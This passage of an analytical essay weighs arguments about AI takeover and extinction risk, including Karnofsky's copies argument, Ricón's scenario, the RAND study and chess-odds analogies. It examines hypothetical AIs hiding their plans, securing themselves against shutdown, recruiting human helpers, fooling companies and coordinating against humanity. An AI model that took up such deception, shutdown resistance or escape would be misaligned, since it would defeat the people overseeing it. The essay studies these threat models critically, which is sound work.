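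It would also be harder to say how large a margin is enough, because people, unlike gravity, strengthen their defences when they notice an intruder. An engineer designing a rocket can look up the strength of aluminium and double the thickness, but no similar table shows how quickly a government would react to something it had never seen before.

### From possible to soon

Even a design with wide margins shows only what somebody could eventually build. The economist Robin Hanson made this point in *My Critique Of Drexler*, a 2013 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He admires Drexler's engineering and accepts that physical law allows advanced nanotechnology, but he argues that the method gives little evidence of how soon people will develop it. Drexler's conclusions about physics are consistent with a few more centuries of growth at the current rate, or millennia of growth at a tenth of that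 rate. Hanson guessed that in the 27 years since Drexler's first book, the world had come 10–30% of the way without speeding up, so one to three centuries remained.

Hanson also objected to the idea that nanotechnology would arrive suddenly, quoting the saying that "one shouldn't confuse a clear vision with a short distance." Drexler worried that one country might gain a huge military lead, but Hanson found no argument for this beyond the fact that someone who already had full nanotechnology could do many things quickly. Jet aircraft can circle the world fast, he wrote, but that hardly implied that the first country to have any industry could conquer the world.

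The method's successes support him on timing. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman pointed out that the laws of physics should let people write the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* on the head of a pin, as Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014) recount in *Exploratory Engineering in AI*. In 2007, 48 years later, Israeli scientists printed a shorter text, the Hebrew Bible, on an area smaller than a pinhead. The first rocket reached space 41 years after Tsiolkovsky's calculation.

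In terms of the formula, Hanson's objection is that a physically possible plan may not be in *A*, the set of plans the agent could carry out at the time of the story. One of his readers replied in the comments that his estimate assumes human researchers. The strength of this reply depends on how much of the remaining work is thinking. Suppose 200 years of work remain at the human pace, and an AI thinks a million times faster. If all of the work were thinking, the AI would finish in under two hours. If 5% of that time were experiments and construction that can't go any faster, the AI would need ten years. It could finish in a week only if the slow part were no more than about a ten-thousandth of the total. The slow part isn't fixed, since a brilliant AI might need far fewer experiments than people would, or run many at once. But anyone telling a story in which the AI takes a week needs some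 reason to think the slow part is that small.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, thinks people have worked hard on how good AIs might become but have barely studied how difficult particular technologies are. Its *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes a forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra that superhuman AIs will probably develop molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two of beginning to invent their own technologies. Epoch AI proposes that some researchers choose one technology and define it precisely, state how many AIs there are, how fast they run and what equipment they control, then estimate how long the AIs would take to develop it. The only public example it could think of was by Damon Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour and found that the system could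 double in size within weeks.

Nobody knows how to model a superintelligence, so Epoch AI suggests asking what a billion AIs could do if each were as good as the top human experts. This is a lower-bound argument, because if those AIs could build nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could. A negative answer would prove less, because smarter AIs might still succeed, but it would show which extra abilities a takeover story has to assume.

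Epoch AI also admits that it chose Tsiolkovsky and a similar success, Arthur C. Clarke's proposal for communications satellites, because they support its case. It adds that a full list of such attempts might look much worse. People who write takeover stories make a similar selection when they choose which plan to publish.

### The optimizer's curse

*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that when people use imperfect estimates to choose the best of several options, the chosen option usually turns out worse than its estimate, even if the estimates are right on average. An option can rank first because it is good or because someone overrated it, so overrated options are overrepresented among those chosen.

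Their simplest illustration, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes, has three options whose true values are all zero. The estimates vary around zero with a standard deviation of one. On average, the highest of the three estimates is 0.85, all of which is error.

The same thing can happen to somebody comparing takeover plots. Suppose an author thinks of three plans, each of which really has a 30% chance of working. The author's estimate for each plan is equally likely to be 10%, 30% or 50%, so it is right on average. The author then writes up the plan with the highest estimate:

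- The chance that at least one plan gets an estimate of 50% is 1 − (2/3)³, or 19/27.
- The chance that the highest estimate is 30% is 7/27.
- The chance that all three estimates are 10% is 1/27.

The average estimate for the chosen plan is therefore (19 × 50% + 7 × 30% + 1 × 10%) / 27, or about 43%, although its real chance is still 30%. With ten plans to choose from, the average estimate rises to almost 50%. An author who picked the most convincing of many plots should therefore trust it less than an equally convincing plot that was the only one tried.

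The errors would mostly be steps whose difficulty the author didn't see. The author drops a plot with obvious obstacles, but a plot whose obstacles lie in a field the author doesn't know looks strong and may end up in the book.

The effect is smaller when some plans are much better than others, because then the best plan tends to win on merit. In their *Correction to* the earlier paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) fixed some wrong numbers from a simulation and still found less disappointment as the gap between the options' true values grew. Authors may also choose a plot for reasons other than its apparent strength. Yudkowsky picked nanotechnology for the detailed analysis behind it, which should reduce the error. But he and Soares picked the Sable setup partly for its plausibility, and choosing on that basis favors overrated plans.

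Smith and Winkler's remedy is a Bayesian adjustment, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". One starts from what plans of this kind are usually worth and moves only part of the way towards the new estimate:

adjusted estimate = usual value + *w* × (estimate − usual value)

The weight *w* is close to 1 if errors in the estimates are small compared with the real differences between plans, and close to 0 if the estimates are mostly noise. If plans like this one usually have a 10% chance of working, the estimate for this one is 50%, and *w* is one half, the adjusted estimate is 30%. In the example with three equally good plans, *w* would be zero, and the adjustment would bring the 43% back down to 30%. Nobody has a record of past AI takeover attempts from which to calculate the usual chance, so any figure for it would be a guess. A more practical remedy is to ask people who had no part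 in choosing the plan to estimate its chances. Their errors may be just as large, but those errors won't have affected which plan was chosen.

The formula still holds, so an agent that can use the author's plan succeeds with probability at least *V*(*p*). But *V*(*p*) is the plan's real chance of success, and the author has only an estimate of it, which is probably too high.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

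Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this problem when they compare AI to the chess program Stockfish, because nobody needs a plan to predict who will win. Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* makes the same point about a visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport. The visitor doesn't know the city and can't predict the car's turns, but can predict where it will end up. According to Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, as an AI program gets smarter, people become less able to predict its exact actions and more confident about the outcome.

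Yudkowsky says the prediction requires the visitor to know that the friend wants to get to the airport, plans well enough and knows the city. It must also be possible to get there in time. If the flight leaves in ten minutes and the airport is an hour away, even a better driver won't make it.

In ordinary chess the players start with equal pieces, and strong engines have beaten people from that position so often that we can expect them to win without examining the moves. In a conflict between an AI and humanity, people would start with an advantage, because they would control the power stations, the armies and the buildings where the AI runs. Strong chess players have long given "odds" by starting without some of their pieces, and such games can test how much of this kind of advantage skill can overcome.

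### Chess at odds

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal describes playing Stockfish 14 with some of its pieces removed. He estimated his own rating at about 1,100 and Stockfish's at about 3,550, which would give him roughly one chance in 1.3 million of winning an even game. When Stockfish started without its queen, he won nine games out of ten. When it started without its two bishops, Stockfish won about half the games. When it started without a rook, he lost about 20 games before he managed a draw, and he needed about 30 more to win one.

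Playing Stockfish with an extra queen, titotal tried to avoid disasters and exchange pieces whenever he could. In the usual point values, he began with 39 points to Stockfish's 30, a 30% advantage. Exchanging all the bishops and knights would make it 27 to 18, a 50% advantage, and leave Stockfish fewer pieces to set traps with. He was answering Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and had compared fighting a superintelligence to an amateur playing a grandmaster. By the same reasoning, titotal wrote, it would be obvious that Stockfish could beat him without its queen, but it couldn't.

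Later results make the handicap look less decisive. Stockfish isn't designed to play from a lost position against a weak opponent, but volunteers have built versions of another chess engine, Leela, for odds games, training them against programs that imitate human players. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who works on the project, reported in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) that a person now needed to be nearly as strong as an international master, the title below grandmaster, to break even in fast games against a Leela without a queen. The results below come from that report and from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

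| Leela's handicap | Human players | Starting time for the human | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | 3 minutes | Leela won 39, drew 11, lost 9 |
| A rook | 17 players rated about 1,900 to 2,460 | 90 minutes | Leela won 18, drew 8, lost 5 |
| Two knights | Mostly lower-rated players | 90 minutes | Leela won 1, drew 3, lost 1 |
| A queen, in return for a knight | Jeffery Xiong, a top grandmaster | 3 minutes | Xiong won 20–14 |

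More than a dozen titled players tried the queen-for-knight challenge at that speed, and only Xiong came out ahead, after losing on his first day. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast players, lost 14–2 to Leela when it played without a knight. He also lost 9.5–4.5 when it played without a rook. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Kaufman reports that this second loss surprised Nakamura, who had expected the larger handicap to help him more than it did.

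Kaufman calculates that moving from 3-minute to 90-minute games improved the humans' performance in rook-odds games by about 600 rating points. A player rated 600 points below an ordinary opponent would score about 3% of the points. Kaufman estimates that in 90-minute games, a player rated about 2,400 would break even against Leela if it started without a rook, and one rated about 2,600 if it started without a knight. The world's best players are rated well above 2,600, so by his estimate they could beat Leela in long games even if it gave up only a knight.

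Some of the online results probably overstate Leela's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* points out that people who start winning tend to stop or choose a harder handicap, while people who keep losing carry on, and that many of them copy Leela's fast play. The 90-minute match offered cash prizes for wins and draws, so people had a reason to play seriously. Leela's opponents still lost more often than they won, and none won a game with an accuracy score below 97%. But there were only 31 rook-odds games, and many of the players were teenagers who were probably stronger than their ratings.

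Skill also matters less when there are few resources to apply it to. A commenter on the same post, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess in his life, describes beating Leela after several attempts when it started without its bishops and knights. Once Leela had only a few pieces left, he could check every reply it might make. With only a king, it could not beat anyone who knew how to play.

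These games are evidence against both the view that the smarter side always wins and the view that a large material advantage makes people safe. Starting a queen ahead, titotal beat a stronger engine, but grandmasters lost to an opponent that started without a rook. A better program also got a different result at the same handicap, so one engine's failure at a given handicap is poor evidence that no engine could overcome it.

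Nobody knows what chess handicap would match humanity's head start over an AI. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that a novice who can't foresee a chess program's moves still knows that it won't upset the board. An AI in the real world isn't limited to a fixed list of moves. It could hide, invent new tools or persuade people to change sides, and titotal agrees that these options favour the smarter side. But he adds that people's advantage in resources could be far greater than in any chess game if they caught the AI early. Leela's odds versions had also played more than a million games by December 2025, whereas an AI planning a takeover might get no practice against a whole civilisation, and a failed attempt would warn everyone.

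### Assuming an all-powerful AI

Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter makes the conservative engineering assumption that an AI might have absolute power. This assumption doesn't depend on a takeover story or an analogy to chess. He later turned it into a test in *Omnipotence test for AI safety* (2016), where he asks designers to suppose that their AI suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose. If the result would be bad, he asks why they wrote a program that in some sense wanted to hurt them and lacked only the knowledge and power to do it.

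An engineer can design a footbridge to hold people packed shoulder to shoulder without predicting such a crowd, so showing that the town has too few residents to fill the bridge would not refute the design. Yudkowsky's test is likewise a design standard. Adopting it doesn't show that any AI could take over the world, and an AI could still fail it even if nanotechnology is impossible.

The assumption can make the test too strict. Developers may have no method that would make an AI safe at unlimited power, and a system would fail the test even if its weakness or close human monitoring made it safe in practice. Some researchers deliberately rely on such limits to get useful work out of AIs of roughly human ability. They can reasonably reject the test for those systems, provided they can tell when an AI has outgrown the limits.

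To be cautious, a designer who wants a safe system should assume that the AI may be stronger than expected, while an author who wants to show that an AI could win should assume that it is weaker than expected, because a plan that works for a weak AI should also work for a strong one. Assuming that an AI thinks a million times faster than a person is therefore cautious in a safety test but generous in a takeover story.

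## Arguments for feasibility that use only known technology

An author can give critics fewer assumptions to attack by taking powers away from the AI and checking whether it could still win. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI could build the nanomachinery in Yudkowsky's plot, and a 50% chance that the rest of the plot would then work. That reader gives the whole plot a 10% chance. If the author replaces the nanomachinery with a step the reader thinks is 60% likely to work, and nothing else changes, the plot's chance rises to 30%.

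Limiting the AI to known technology usually changes other parts of the story, because an AI with fewer powers needs more time or more help from people, and either can add a new doubtful step. These arguments also assume one technology that is not yet known, an AI that can do roughly what a skilled person can do at a computer.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asks readers of his Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) to suppose that, "for some weird reason", people keep building AIs that coordinate with each other to overthrow humanity. He leaves the question of why AIs might do that to other posts. By "defeat" he means that the AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

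Karnofsky considers an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely could do, and need not be any cleverer. It is dangerous because its developer can copy it. He describes the usual case, in which a superintelligence invents overwhelming weapons or manipulates people at will, only briefly before setting it aside.

His estimate of the number of copies relies on the fact that training a model takes far more computing than running it. He takes his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, which estimates how much computing a human-level AI would need partly by comparison with the brain. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ FLOP and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second:

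10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million years

A developer could use as much computing power as it took to train the AI to run several hundred million copies of it for a year each. Karnofsky says this is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, and research how to run more copies on the hardware they had.

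The number of copies depends only on the ratio of the two figures. If running a copy took ten times as much computing power as Karnofsky assumed, there would be about 32 million copies. He chose his figures to fit an AI that arrives around 2036, which was early by Cotra's estimates. He notes that her central assumptions would give a larger number of copies.

### What computing capacity in 2026 does to the estimate

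Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many AI agents the world's AI chips could run at once. They defined an agent as one continuously running session of a model like those behind today's coding tools. High-bandwidth memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make, so they estimated the number of chips from projected memory shipments from 2025 to 2027, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run.

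An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, as much as 4.2 people with 40-hour jobs. That makes it possible to put both estimates in the same units:

| Estimate | Hardware | Running at once | Equivalent full-time workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | The computing that trained one model, spread over a year | About 317 million | About 1.3 billion |
| Li and Bye, most capable models | AI chips made worldwide, 2025–2027 | About 33–167 million | 140–700 million |
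| Li and Bye, a cheaper model | The same chips | About 1.9 billion | 8 billion |

The chips from those three years could run between a tenth and a half of Karnofsky's number with the most capable models, or six times his number with a cheaper model, though Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes the higher figure as an upper bound. Karnofsky was imagining the mid-2030s, so his number now seems much less extravagant than it did in 2022.

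However, he was counting the agents one developer could run, while Li and Bye count all the world's new chips, some of which may wait for data centres. If one company had a fifth of those chips and used them all for its best model, it could run about 7–33 million agents. That is still several times the size of the US armed forces, but well short of several hundred million. The gap could close quickly. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times. If agent capacity kept growing at that rate, a tenfold gap would close in about a year and a half, though nobody knows whether it will.

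The 2026 figures therefore remove much of the doubt about hardware. They are weaker evidence about ability. Karnofsky's copies can do anything a remote worker can, but Li and Bye count hours and note that the quality of agents' work varies.

### From a large population to a victory

People could respond to a hostile population of AIs by switching off its servers. Karnofsky grants that this would make things harder for the AIs, but he expects that they could "find some way to achieve security from human shutdown." This is the non-constructive argument again, applied to the plan's most vulnerable step. He gives examples in an appendix. The AIs might recruit people to rent property and servers for them, or fool a company into believing that its AIs are working for it. If AIs already operated military equipment, they might defend some territory or make a deal with a government.

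Some of these steps have close precedents. People rent servers for clients they have never met, and fraudsters have deceived large companies for years. The number of copies also gives the plan a margin, since even if 90% of them had to do honest work to avoid suspicion, about 32 million would be left for the plot.

Having more copies makes a secret harder to keep, though. If each of 317 million copies had a one-in-a-million chance per year of giving the plot away, people would get about 317 warnings a year. If the chance were one in a billion, and the copies' mistakes were independent, there would still be a 27% chance of at least one warning each year. But identical copies may not make independent mistakes, and people may ignore the warnings they get. Karnofsky expects scattered incidents that don't persuade the world to stop using AI. He compares the situation to a revolution, in which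 people can quickly go from waiting to fighting once they see a chance of winning together.

A plan that needs hundreds of millions of AIs might also fail if people restricted AI to a small part of the world's computers. Karnofsky thinks this restriction could be more dangerous in some ways, because a single escaped AI could copy itself onto the unused computers with little competition. The researcher Carl Shulman calls such computers "dry tinder". But the AI would have to break into systems, find helpers and earn money while it still had few copies, so this version of the plan depends more on skill and luck.

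Others object that many companies and governments will have AIs, which will keep each other in check. Karnofsky answers that this doesn't help if the AIs side with each other, since the outcome then depends on the total strength of AIs against that of humans. He suggests that they could coordinate by email, but email wouldn't give AIs from rival developers a common aim. If half of them sided with people, humanity would have an enormous workforce of its own. Karnofsky's opening supposition rules this out, so a reader who finds that supposition unlikely can accept all his arithmetic and still doubt that the AIs would win.

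### Ricón's version without science fiction

José Luis Ricón, who writes the blog Nintil, had trouble judging takeover stories because so many relied on things that might be physically impossible. In *Set Sail For Fail?* he removes three of them: advanced nanotechnology, an AI that repeatedly improves itself, and superhuman powers of persuasion. He argues that one should use only the premises a conclusion needs.

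Ricón's AI descends from large language models and runs on familiar kinds of chips. Any weapon it designed would look familiar to a modern engineer, and it can't manipulate people better than the best human con artist. But it has a very accurate picture of the world, a perfect memory that initially contains all public data, and better strategic planning than people have. It is also fast. Ricón suggests imagining an AI that can do any intellectual task a living person can do, 100 times faster. In one day it could do as much thinking as a person does in 300 eight-hour working days.

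Ricón also gives the AI an openly hostile goal, making Earth uninhabitable, so that he can examine whether it would win separately from why it would fight. Like Karnofsky, he makes the AI's abilities easier to believe in but assumes its motive. He also draws a weaker conclusion, that such a system could pose "various degrees of risk", and accepts that it poses fewer kinds of risk than a system that can improve itself without limit.

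The AI's surroundings matter more in Ricón's version than in Yudkowsky's. Ricón writes that a data centre in the middle of the Amazon jungle could do nothing of interest, and that an AI in seventeenth-century London would have few options. His AI is dangerous because strangers can rent computing power more or less anonymously, and because people do so much through screens, where a machine can pass for a person. Governments and companies can change some of these conditions, for example by requiring cloud providers to check who their customers are, but they can't change what physics allows nanomachinery to do. A plan that uses only known technology may therefore stop working when people change their defences, or start working when they put AI in charge of more equipment. Ricón thinks that making society more resilient might be easier than making AIs want the right things.

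### The RAND study

Researchers at RAND, an American think tank known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, took the opposite approach and tried to find out whether any plan would finish the job. Michael Vermeer proposed the study and carried it out with two colleagues, Lathrop and Moon. Their report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, came out in May 2025. Vermeer explained the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

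A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat to humanity, which one good scenario would refute. They asked how an AI might use nuclear war, pathogens or climate change to kill every human being. They didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction, and they considered only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would want to.

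Vermeer explains the difficulty with some arithmetic about survivors. If *N* is the world's population, *r* the fraction of people an attack reaches, and *f* the fraction of those people it kills, then

survivors = *N* × (1 − *r* × *f*)

In a population of 8.1 billion, an attack that reached everyone and killed 99.99% of them would leave about 810,000 alive. Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000, an attack would have to kill more than 99.9999% of humanity. It would also have to reach almost everyone, because if one person in a thousand stayed out of reach, about 8 million would survive even if the attack killed everybody else.

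The team reached different conclusions about the three threats. They concluded that some people would most likely survive even if all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads were used, because people are too numerous and too spread out. They wrote that they "could find no plausible way" for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

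They were less sure about pathogens. In his article, Vermeer calls a pandemic a plausible extinction threat and says nearly complete lethality is probably achievable. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them afterwards. The report is more guarded, saying the team could not determine whether the scenario was a likely extinction risk but "cannot rule out the possibility."

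Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. Deliberate heating with gases much more potent than carbon dioxide could make the whole planet uninhabitable. According to The Sociable, the team called this scenario "a potential falsification of our hypothesis" but found it unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing it. They thought they had found a physically possible way to cause extinction, but had not shown that an AI could carry it out against people trying to stop it.

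The survivor arithmetic also covers each threat separately. The Sociable reports that Vermeer and his colleagues recognised that a capable adversary might combine several methods, so no single one would have to kill nearly everyone. They added that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so one that looks large enough to recover might not be.

### Four capabilities

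Across the three threats, the team found four things an AI would need:

- the objective of causing human extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

Vermeer writes that the attempt would fail if the AI lacked any one of them. Each is therefore a shared step, meaning a step required by every route the team studied. The fourth is easy to overlook. As people died, the power stations and data centres would stop working while the AI still had survivors to find.

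Current systems don't have all four capabilities. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's view that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. To do so, AI would have to become much better at long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown, among other things. But Axios also points to recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously. Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps by accident.

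The first capability may be less necessary than it looks. Vermeer and his colleagues found that extinction by their three routes would not be plausible "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome", as quoted in The Sociable. But if people died as a side effect of the AI's industry, as they might in the Sable story, the AI would only need to want the industry and not care about the people. The RAND team didn't study this case, in which the AI has already won control of the planet.

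### Control without killing everyone

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that works to inform the public about threats to human survival, objected that people who seize power seldom do it by killing all their subjects. It gave the example of the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, after which the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. An AI that had gained control in a similar way could cause human extinction later, by any means and over any length of time.

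The ratio understates the force the surrender required. German troops had already invaded the Netherlands, and the Dutch had reason to expect more bombing if they fought on. An AI would need some comparable way to make resistance look hopeless. Still, the objection makes two of the four capabilities much less demanding at the moment of takeover. An AI in control could keep human maintainers at work until it had robots to replace them. It would no longer need to hide, and isolated communities would have nobody to protect them. The survivor arithmetic would then be little help in determining who was in charge.

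The RAND result is therefore compatible with Karnofsky's, because he counts enslavement and containment as defeat, while Vermeer and his colleagues were looking only for extinction. Even if the RAND team were right about every scenario, Karnofsky's AIs might still win. But the Observatory has not shown that they would, because its sketch leaves open how an AI gets control. Karnofsky's argument has much the same gap, because it leaves open how the AIs survive the period when people could still turn them off.

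### Methods nobody has thought of

The Observatory also asked why a superintelligence would limit itself to three methods. In its view, Vermeer and his colleagues had tried to predict the choices of something much more intelligent than themselves.

One reader of the Observatory's reply answered that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools, and that the critics should begin by producing a counterexample. This is a fair demand for the RAND hypothesis, which is that no one can describe a certain kind of scenario. Critics can refute it by describing one, but saying that a superintelligence would think of something isn't enough.

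A critic may have good reasons not to answer in full, since publishing a convincing plan for killing everyone is dangerous. The critic could still name a general kind of method that the team left out, explain why the obvious defences would fail, and show the details privately to people qualified to judge them. The Observatory's suggestion that control would come before extinction is a partial answer, because it identifies something the study left out.

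Ricón, who takes AI risk seriously, also resists the claim that an AI will always find a way. People who defend that claim sometimes point out that a person in the tenth century could not have imagined air conditioning. Ricón replies that such a person didn't know the relevant physics, whereas people today roughly know the laws of physics and something about how societies work. He expects an AI's high-level steps to be recognisable, though its detailed reasoning might be alien. It would gather resources and protect itself, at first through the internet, and would eventually have to direct people or build robots. He thinks people could draw up a fairly complete list of such steps, and that expecting surprises shouldn't stop them from trying.

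He may be too confident about the list. Someone can know the laws of physics without knowing which machines are practical, just as someone can know the rules of chess and still overlook moves. But the Observatory still has to answer his reply, because the more possible methods a list covers, the more a critic needs to say about what is missing from it.

### How much a failed search proves

A failed search is evidence against something to the extent that the search would have found it if it were there. If someone looks carefully in three rooms of a ten-room house and doesn't find their keys, the keys are probably in one of the other seven rooms or somewhere else.

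Let *q* be a reader's probability, before the search, that a workable scenario exists, and let *d* be the chance that the researchers would find it if it did. Assuming that they never mistake an unworkable scenario for a workable one, the probability after a failed search is

*q* × (1 − *d*) / (1 − *q* × *d*)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a workable scenario exists. If *d*, the researchers' chance of finding one that exists, was 95%, their failure should lower the reader's estimate to about 5%. Now suppose the methods they examined cover 40% of the places where a workable scenario might be, and they had a 75% chance of recognising one there. Then *d* is 30%, and the estimate should fall only to about 41%. These numbers are invented, but they show why it matters which options a team examined, because even a perfect study of some threats can't do much to rule out others.

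The amount of work matters as well. Three researchers who spent a full year on nothing else would have put in three person-years, while Karnofsky's copies could put in more than 300 million. The copies might therefore find a plan that a small team would miss, provided that one exists.

The RAND researchers knew about national security, which should have helped them spot practical obstacles that writers of takeover stories miss. They were also sceptical of AI extinction, and Vermeer writes that they had to set that scepticism aside before they began. Sceptics may give up on a scenario too early, so their failure to make one work is weaker evidence than the same failure by people who expected to succeed. For the same reason, anything sceptics find that counts against their own hypothesis is stronger evidence.

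The nuclear scenario was the only one in which the team came close to finding no route at all. They left the pathogen scenario open, and in the geoengineering scenario they found a threat that could be real but had no clear role for an AI. The study doesn't prove that AI can't kill everyone, because its hypothesis includes the word "conclusively", and a scenario can fall short of that standard and still be quite likely to work.

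People who find a workable plan may also keep it to themselves, which makes the absence of published plans weaker evidence that none exists. In the second example, if the researchers would publish only half of the workable scenarios they found, the chance of a reader hearing about one would fall from 30% to 15%, and hearing nothing should lower that reader's estimate only from 50% to about 46%. A team could reduce this problem without releasing the plan by saying publicly whether it had withheld anything and letting outside experts check the withheld material.

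## Why a possible route does not give a probability

Suppose a team found a workable plan for a takeover, and outside experts confirmed it. The existence claim would be true, but the probability of a takeover could still be almost anything, because it depends on all the other ways a takeover could happen and on whether any AI would try.

### One route and all the routes

Let *R*₁ be the event that an AI follows one particular route to its end, *R*₂ the event that an AI follows another, and so on. A takeover happens if any of these events happens, so its probability is that of their union:

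P(takeover) = P(*R*₁ or *R*₂ or … or *R*ₙ)

The probability of a takeover is at least the probability of the most likely route and at most the sum of the probabilities of all the routes. If there were exactly ten routes and each had a 1% chance, the total probability would be between 1% and 10%.

The lower limit may be too low to be useful. Suppose each ticket in a lottery has one chance in ten million of winning, and someone writes a detailed story about a plumber who wins. If people buy 30 million tickets with random numbers, there is a 95% chance that somebody wins. If they buy only 100,000, the chance is about 1%. The plumber's own chance is one in ten million in both cases, so his story doesn't help us estimate the chance that somebody wins.

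A reader who gives the whole Sable plot one chance in a million can conclude only that the probability of a takeover is at least one in a million, which both a confident sceptic and a convinced pessimist could accept.

People who follow the subject closely disagree enormously. Axios collected estimates of "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, puts it at 99.99%, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, at 10–25%. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks such a catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The estimates differ partly because some people take "doom" to mean extinction and others take it to mean loss of control. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, gives 10–20% but says that people who offer such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling."

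### What a high figure also needs

An author who wants to get from one workable plan to a high probability has more to argue for. Somebody has to build an AI that could carry out such a plan. The AI has to want the outcome, or want something that would bring it about. It has to get the chance, which means that nobody corrects it, confines it or shuts it down first. And it needs enough other routes that it would probably still win if people blocked the one in the story. As a product:

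P(takeover) = P(built) × P(wants it | built) × P(gets the chance | built and wants it) × P(some route works | all of these)

A takeover story mostly bears on whether some route works. Suppose a reader gives the other three factors 80%, 30% and 50%, and at first thinks that an AI with the motive and the chance would win 40% of the time. The product of all four is about 5%. If a very good story raises the 40% to 95%, the product rises to about 11%. No story about how the AI wins could raise it above 12%, because that is the product of the other three factors.

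The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sets aside the first factor, whether anyone builds the AI. Max Harms, who works on alignment at Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, stresses this in a reply to the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who reviewed the book critically. Harms writes that it is not easy to predict whether people will build superintelligence soon, and he dislikes p(doom) partly because it merges that question with what would happen if they did. In the example, the probability given that somebody builds the AI is about 14%.

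Harms, a committed defender of the book, also thinks a non-expert who finishes it as pessimistic as its authors has made a mistake. In his view, no single book on a wild and controversial subject should leave anyone extremely confident. He says the authors' own confidence comes from years of looking for solutions and not finding any.

### A predictable end to an unpredictable path

In *One Extinction Scenario*, on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that an outcome can be "more predictable than the pathway" when many paths lead to it. They don't try to add up the probabilities of those paths.

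Kelsey Piper's review of the book in The Argument, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, makes the same point using children as examples. A five-year-old who tries to play one parent off against the other doesn't realise that the parents can text each other. A child who plans to trap a parent in a room and eat the ice cream doesn't know what it would take to keep an adult there, and we can predict that the parent will get out without knowing how.

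But an unpredictable path does not always have a predictable end. Nobody can predict the course of a raindrop down a mountainside. If the whole slope drains into one lake, the drop will end up there whatever course it takes, but a drop that falls near the ridge could end up in either of two lakes. Someone who claims that the end of the AI story is easy to predict therefore has to show what makes nearly every path lead there.

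In Piper's example, the parent wants to get out and will try something else if the first attempt fails. An AI that wanted to take over would do the same, so there is good reason to think that some route would work if the AI were capable enough. This argument assumes that the AI wants to take over and gives no reason to think it would.

### Several plans at each obstacle

Within the single plot of the Sable story, Yudkowsky and Soares give Sable several options "where feasible", to illustrate that the story ends badly whichever one Sable takes.

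Options like these can make a large difference. Suppose the plot has five obstacles, and Sable has one way past each that works half the time. Its chance of passing all five is about 3%. If Sable instead has three ways past each obstacle, each with an independent 50% chance of working, its chance of passing any one obstacle is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. Its chance of passing all five is then 0.875⁵, or about 51%.

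With three options at each of five obstacles, the plot has 3⁵, or 243, possible paths. These paths combine the same 15 options, so if all three options at one obstacle fail, every path fails. If the 243 paths were instead independent, with a 3% chance each, at least one would almost certainly work.

The options at an obstacle may not be independent either. Three ways of copying a file out of a company could all fail because the company watches its network well. If the options at each obstacle always succeeded or failed together, Sable's chance would drop back to 3%. Some steps also have no alternative in the story, such as Sable coming to want things its makers didn't intend. If a reader gives that step a 20% chance, the 51% falls to about 10%.

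The extra options show that the plot doesn't depend on a single trick. Showing that there are many independent routes would require stories that share few steps, and Harms suggests some candidates. One rogue AI among many well-behaved ones might hold humanity hostage with a weapon. AIs might outcompete people economically until people had little control left, or persuade them to hand over control. Better monitoring at one company wouldn't block all of these routes, and the economic one doesn't require any AI to plot in secret. But these are only sketches, and someone would have to estimate how likely each one is and how much they overlap.

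### Soares's argument that ruin is disjunctive

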